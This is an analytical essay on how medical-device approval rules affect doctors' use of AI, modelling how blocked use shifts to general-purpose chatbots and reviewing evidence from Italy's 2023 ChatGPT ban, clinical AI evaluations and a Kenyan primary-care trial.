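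The request also shows that hospitals care about a product's legal status. A hospital that buys software the FDA merely tolerates has to consider what happens if the agency changes its mind. The AHA also asked the FDA to clarify or remove guidance that lets unregulated wellness products advise users to see a clinician, and it wants standards for how vendors evaluate AI devices after deployment, so it is not seeking fewer rules for everything.

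Hospitals thus seem to care more about whether a product needs clearance than about whether it has been cleared. If so, approval rules indirectly affect mostly the same products they affect directly, such as software that reads scans, handles emergencies or treats patients without a professional. A hospital that would reject an uncleared stroke detector may still give its doctors an uncleared tool that suggests diagnoses.

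## Estimating how much approval slows use

Approval rules hold some products back and barely affect others, so an estimate of their total effect has to include both kinds of product. Slowing can be defined as 1 − (use with the rules ÷ use without them). If doctors would consult AI about 100 patients without the rules and consult it about 80 with them, slowing is 20%. Delay is the extra time the rules add before use reaches a given level, such as half of all doctors using AI.

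Counting blocked products is not enough to work out either figure, because some of the lost use moves to general-purpose models. If approval removes x uses of purpose-built products and a share d of them moves this way, the net loss is x(1 − d).

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the doctors at a hospital would use AI in 100 consultations a week without approval rules, 60 with purpose-built products and 40 with general-purpose models. The rules block 40 of the 60 purpose-built uses. If d is 0.75, doctors turn to a general-purpose model in 30 of those 40 consultations and go without AI in the other 10.

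Purpose-built use falls by two thirds, from 60 to 20, while general-purpose use rises from 40 to 70. Total use therefore falls by only 10%, from 100 to 90. A researcher who surveyed the doctors might not notice a restriction that a medical software company would find severe.

| d | Purpose-built uses | General-purpose uses | Total | Slowing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 8.8 months |
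| 0.25 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 30% | 6.2 months |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 20% | 3.9 months |
| 0.75 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 10% | 1.8 months |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0% | none |

The delay estimates assume that use doubles every year, as it roughly did among British GPs in 2025, and that the rules always cut use by the same percentage. Slowing ranges from nothing to 40% across the rows, even though the regulator does the same thing in each.

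The size of x also matters, and the decision-support exemption keeps it small for ordinary advice in the US. The value of d is probably high for advice and close to zero for alarms and for software that acts on its own. A doctor who can't get a purpose-built tool for suggesting diagnoses can easily ask ChatGPT instead, but a hospital that can't buy a sepsis alert can't replace it with a chatbot, because a chatbot doesn't raise alarms.

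### Italy's month without ChatGPT

To measure d directly, researchers would need a regulator to withhold a product from some doctors but not others, and records of what both groups used. No such study seems to exist. The best-studied block of an AI tool, Italy's in 2023, was a privacy ban rather than an approval rule. Italians lost access to ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April after the national data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected and processed personal data, according to Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*.

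People started looking for ways round the ban at once. Bolici and colleagues analysed 15,005 posts on X and found users helping each other bypass it. Fast-rising Google searches included "pizzagpt", the name of an Italian substitute, and many phrases about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point index, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. Not everyone who searches for a VPN goes on to use one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, so we can't tell from their results what share of users kept their access.

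Researchers have also studied the ban's effects on software developers using GitHub, a site for sharing code, with conflicting results. An early version of the same study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure covered only software releases by developers who listed an organisation on their profile. The 2024 version replaced it, using a larger sample and broader measures, and found no significant effect on output overall, though less experienced developers produced more without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) covered the whole ban, not just its first four working days, and found that productivity fell by 6.4%, and by 15.2% among the newest developers.

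*Beyond Code* also tested whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. It found no evidence that they had, since productivity fell by similar amounts whether or not Copilot supported the programming language. Its check on VPNs is less convincing. It reran the analysis on the first week alone, assuming few people would have set up a VPN by then, but VPN searches had peaked on the first working day.

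The two research teams disagree about whether Italians could use other chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but *Beyond Code* gives later European launch dates for both, which seem more reliable. If those dates are right, Italians had far fewer alternatives than a doctor has now, and switching to another chatbot should be easier today.

The most direct evidence on use comes from finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, ran AI-text detection on financial analysts' work and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Detection software makes mistakes, but the drop in AI use was larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing, as one would expect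 if the effect was real. Although tools for getting round the ban were easy to find, some professionals evidently did not use them, perhaps partly because many employers forbid VPNs on work devices.

None of this gives a value of d for medicine. The Italians were trying to get the same product back, whereas a displaced doctor has to use a different one that may not be linked to patient records. But the doctor needs no workaround, because the general-purpose model is legal and already on their phone. I expect the second difference to matter more for simple questions.

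### Other places to look

The FDA's January 2026 guidance makes a before-and-after comparison possible. If the old policy on single recommendations was blocking many products, their use should have risen afterwards, and if d was high, some of that rise should have replaced use of general-purpose models. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey began nine days after the change, too soon to show much. Weekly use nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026 in Wolters Kluwer's figures, but models also improved over that period, and use doubled among British GPs, who are outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

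A better test would compare two kinds of request within the same product. The FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation about an ordinary infection, but it still regulates software that gives advice on an emergency. Better models should increase both kinds of use, while the new FDA guidance should increase only the first. The test would still miss the effect on companies that had been ignoring the 2022 policy.

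The gap in AI use between American and British doctors has too many other possible explanations to show how much approval slows use. Total use also can't reveal displacement, because a country with strict rules and high displacement (d) would have about as much use as one with loose rules.

Comparing which tools doctors use would be more informative. ChatGPT is the leading tool among British GPs, while the Atlanta hospitalists mostly chose OpenEvidence. We would expect this if stricter rules pushed British doctors towards general-purpose models. But there are other good explanations, since OpenEvidence is aimed at American professionals and GPs write many more letters than hospitalists do.

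Employer bans should be the easiest to study, but so far the only evidence is anecdotal, and log-in records miss use on private phones. An employer may also have imposed a ban after an embarrassing mistake that would have made staff more cautious anyway. Anonymous surveys at several hospitals that introduced bans at different times could separate the effect of the ban from that of the mistake. The surveys still wouldn't measure d for approval rules, because employers can also ban general-purpose models, which the FDA mostly doesn't regulate.

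### What displacement costs

Switching to a general-purpose model does little harm if it gives equally good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variations. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, while doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates, and as a group they beat the best general-purpose models.

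*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. It compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 1,000 benchmark items. According to JMIR, the editors of Nature Medicine received a demand for a retraction and a public apology after the journal published a later version. JMIR also reports a serious objection from peer reviewers, that the general-purpose models may have learned the benchmark answers in training and that the panel of AI models used as judges could favour systems like themselves.

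The NOHARM result looks more relevant to displacement, because its cases resemble the questions doctors ask and the researchers kept most of them private. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, 2026) notes that most evaluations use hypothetical or exam-style questions. But neither study compares approved products with unapproved ones. Clinical tools that answer from the literature mostly don't need clearance in the US, so FDA review can't explain their advantage.

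Doctors also filter what a model tells them, so the estimate can't rest on the model's own score alone. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 US physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They had to avoid AI for two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Their plans were better when AI was available. Yet some physicians didn't use it even then, and those who did exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average. They often left out good suggestions, and their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

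*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a larger benefit. With a language model's help, 46 physicians improved their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's advice, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The decision-support exemption depends on professionals being able to check the basis for a recommendation, but the sources meant to help a doctor catch an error can also make the error more persuasive.

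Both of these studies used written cases. The best trial with real patients is Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It took place in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers a language model, built into the patient record, that automatically checked their work. In a sample of 2,000 visits, expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the model.

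Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. An earlier, larger study of almost the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had linked it to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. That study was not randomised, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI, which had partnered with the clinics.

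The Kenyan tool is closer to a hospital's own wrapper than to a chatbot on a phone, but the trial is still relevant to approval. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rare events such as hospital admissions. A regulator that required such evidence before sale would keep nearly every broad advice tool off the market.

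The results for patients who consult a model themselves are worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in Nature Medicine, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to work through as if they were at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search. Everyone had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms.

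On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at identifying a condition. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important information. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

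These models are very old, and current ones may be much better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, not describing their own pain. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, argues that AI systems need testing with real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials (University of Oxford, 2026). The trial supports this, since the models' exam scores did not predict how well people would do when using them. But a rule requiring such tests for medical devices would probably not cover the general-purpose models the participants used.

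### Harm that nobody has to report

US rules require device manufacturers to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. These duties apply only to devices, so no one has to file a report with the FDA if a doctor follows bad advice from a general-purpose model that isn't a device. The doctor could file one voluntarily, but would have to suspect the model and admit to using it. The hospital may not know that anyone consulted a model.

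The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health. This formally closes part of the gap, but its effect is limited because a developer sees the conversation and rarely learns what happened to the patient afterwards.

Detection is harder still when the AI's error is an omission, such as failing to suggest an important test. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests. If a patient's cancer goes unnoticed for six months because neither the doctor nor the chatbot thought of a scan, the case will look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. In the Kenyan trial, 27 patients went to hospital and six died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. They could judge this because the researchers were following the patients and knew who had used the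 model, which is rarely true when people ask a chatbot about a rash.

A low number of reported injuries is poor evidence that general-purpose models are safe. Comparisons with cleared devices are also unfair, because those devices have a public record of recalls and chatbots have nothing equivalent.

### Do strict rules make patients safer?

Critics of strict rules can argue that the rules push people towards less-tested tools. Whether the critics are right depends on what people would use instead of the blocked product. Let p be the chance that the product gives dangerous advice, g the same chance for a general-purpose model, and n the chance that a doctor without AI makes an equally dangerous mistake. If a share d of the blocked uses moves to a general-purpose model and the rest to doctors without AI, blocking x uses changes the expected number of dangerous errors by x(dg + (1 − d)n − p).

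In the earlier example, x is 40 and d is 0.75. If g is 8% and n is 6% (also invented figures), blocking a product that would have been wrong 3% of the time adds 1.8 dangerous errors a week. If the product would have been wrong 10% of the time, blocking it prevents one error a week. The critics are therefore right only about the first product, and without testing, nobody knows which of the two a company is selling.

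That is a good argument for testing but a weaker one for long delays to products that have already tested well. The critics' case is most convincing for written advice, where d is probably high and doctors will consult some model regardless of what the regulator does.

Defenders of the rules can reply that approval keeps the riskiest functions off the market until someone has checked them. This argument is persuasive for software that sets an insulin dose, starts treatment or determines how soon a radiologist looks at a scan. A chatbot can't easily do the same job, so d is low, and one mistake can injure a patient before anyone reviews it. The argument is less persuasive when a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot how to change an insulin dose and then changes it, because the rules don't prevent that conversation.

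### Why certification works better for aircraft and driverless cars

Approval restricts AI use much more in aircraft. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft together with the software that controls it, and an airline may not replace that software with a program of its own choice. A pilot could ask a chatbot about a difficult landing, but the chatbot can't move the flaps. Similarly, a company needs state permits to run driverless cars on public roads in California, and a general-purpose model on a passenger's phone can't take over the steering.

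In both cases the software has to run on a machine that the authorities already control, so d is close to zero. Medical advice needs no such machine, because a doctor can act on it wherever it came from. An insulin pump is a closer parallel to the aircraft, since it normally runs only the software its maker installed, but some people with diabetes have connected their pumps to dosing software that patients wrote.
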